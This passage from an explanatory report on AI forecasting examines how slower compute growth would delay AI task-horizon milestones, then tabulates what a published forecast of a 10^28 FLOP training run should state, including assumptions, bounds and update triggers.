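If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower pace. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one expected at the start of 2031 would arrive three years late.

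Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's past trend with the company's spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if the trend continues, but in 2033 if spending follows the projections. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A regulator that needs three years to prepare for systems at the 50% level would have to start in 2026 on the trend and in 2030 on the projections.

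The length of the delay also depends on the assumed returns to compute. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, but the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

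The model could also overstate the delays. It assumes that compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the assumption of steady horizon growth now looks doubtful, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If horizon growth sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, the two are not proportional, and a compute slowdown may matter less.

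### What a published forecast should state

Readers face different consequences if a forecast is wrong, and they follow different decision rules. Forecasters should therefore explain what they are counting and what assumptions lie behind the bounds, so readers can decide for themselves. Epoch AI explains its range well by linking its conservative scenario to disappointing AI progress and its aggressive one to investors who expect widespread automation. Readers can then judge which scenario is closer to what is happening.

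For the $10^{28}$ FLOP question, the full statement could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and data definition | Largest published estimate for a final training run by the end of 2028, from a dated copy of Epoch AI's database, with one stated rule for reinforcement learning |
| Years used and why | All yearly increments from 2013 to 2025, because shorter periods are too noisy to average alone |
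| Pooled result | Growth of 4.85x a year and a 76% probability |
| Bounds | 46% and 87% with a bell curve; the lower bound falls to 34% if the curve excludes negative growth |
| Assumption behind the lower bound | Training compute grows only as fast as the computing power of new AI chips, 2.5x a year |
| Assumption behind the upper bound | The pooled rate continues and developers also raise the largest run's share of their chips by 1.4x a year, for 6.9x in total |
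| Observation that would change it | A published estimate of $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP for a 2026 run would move the bounds to 71% and 94%; confirmation that no 2026 run beat the record would move them to 29% and 66% |
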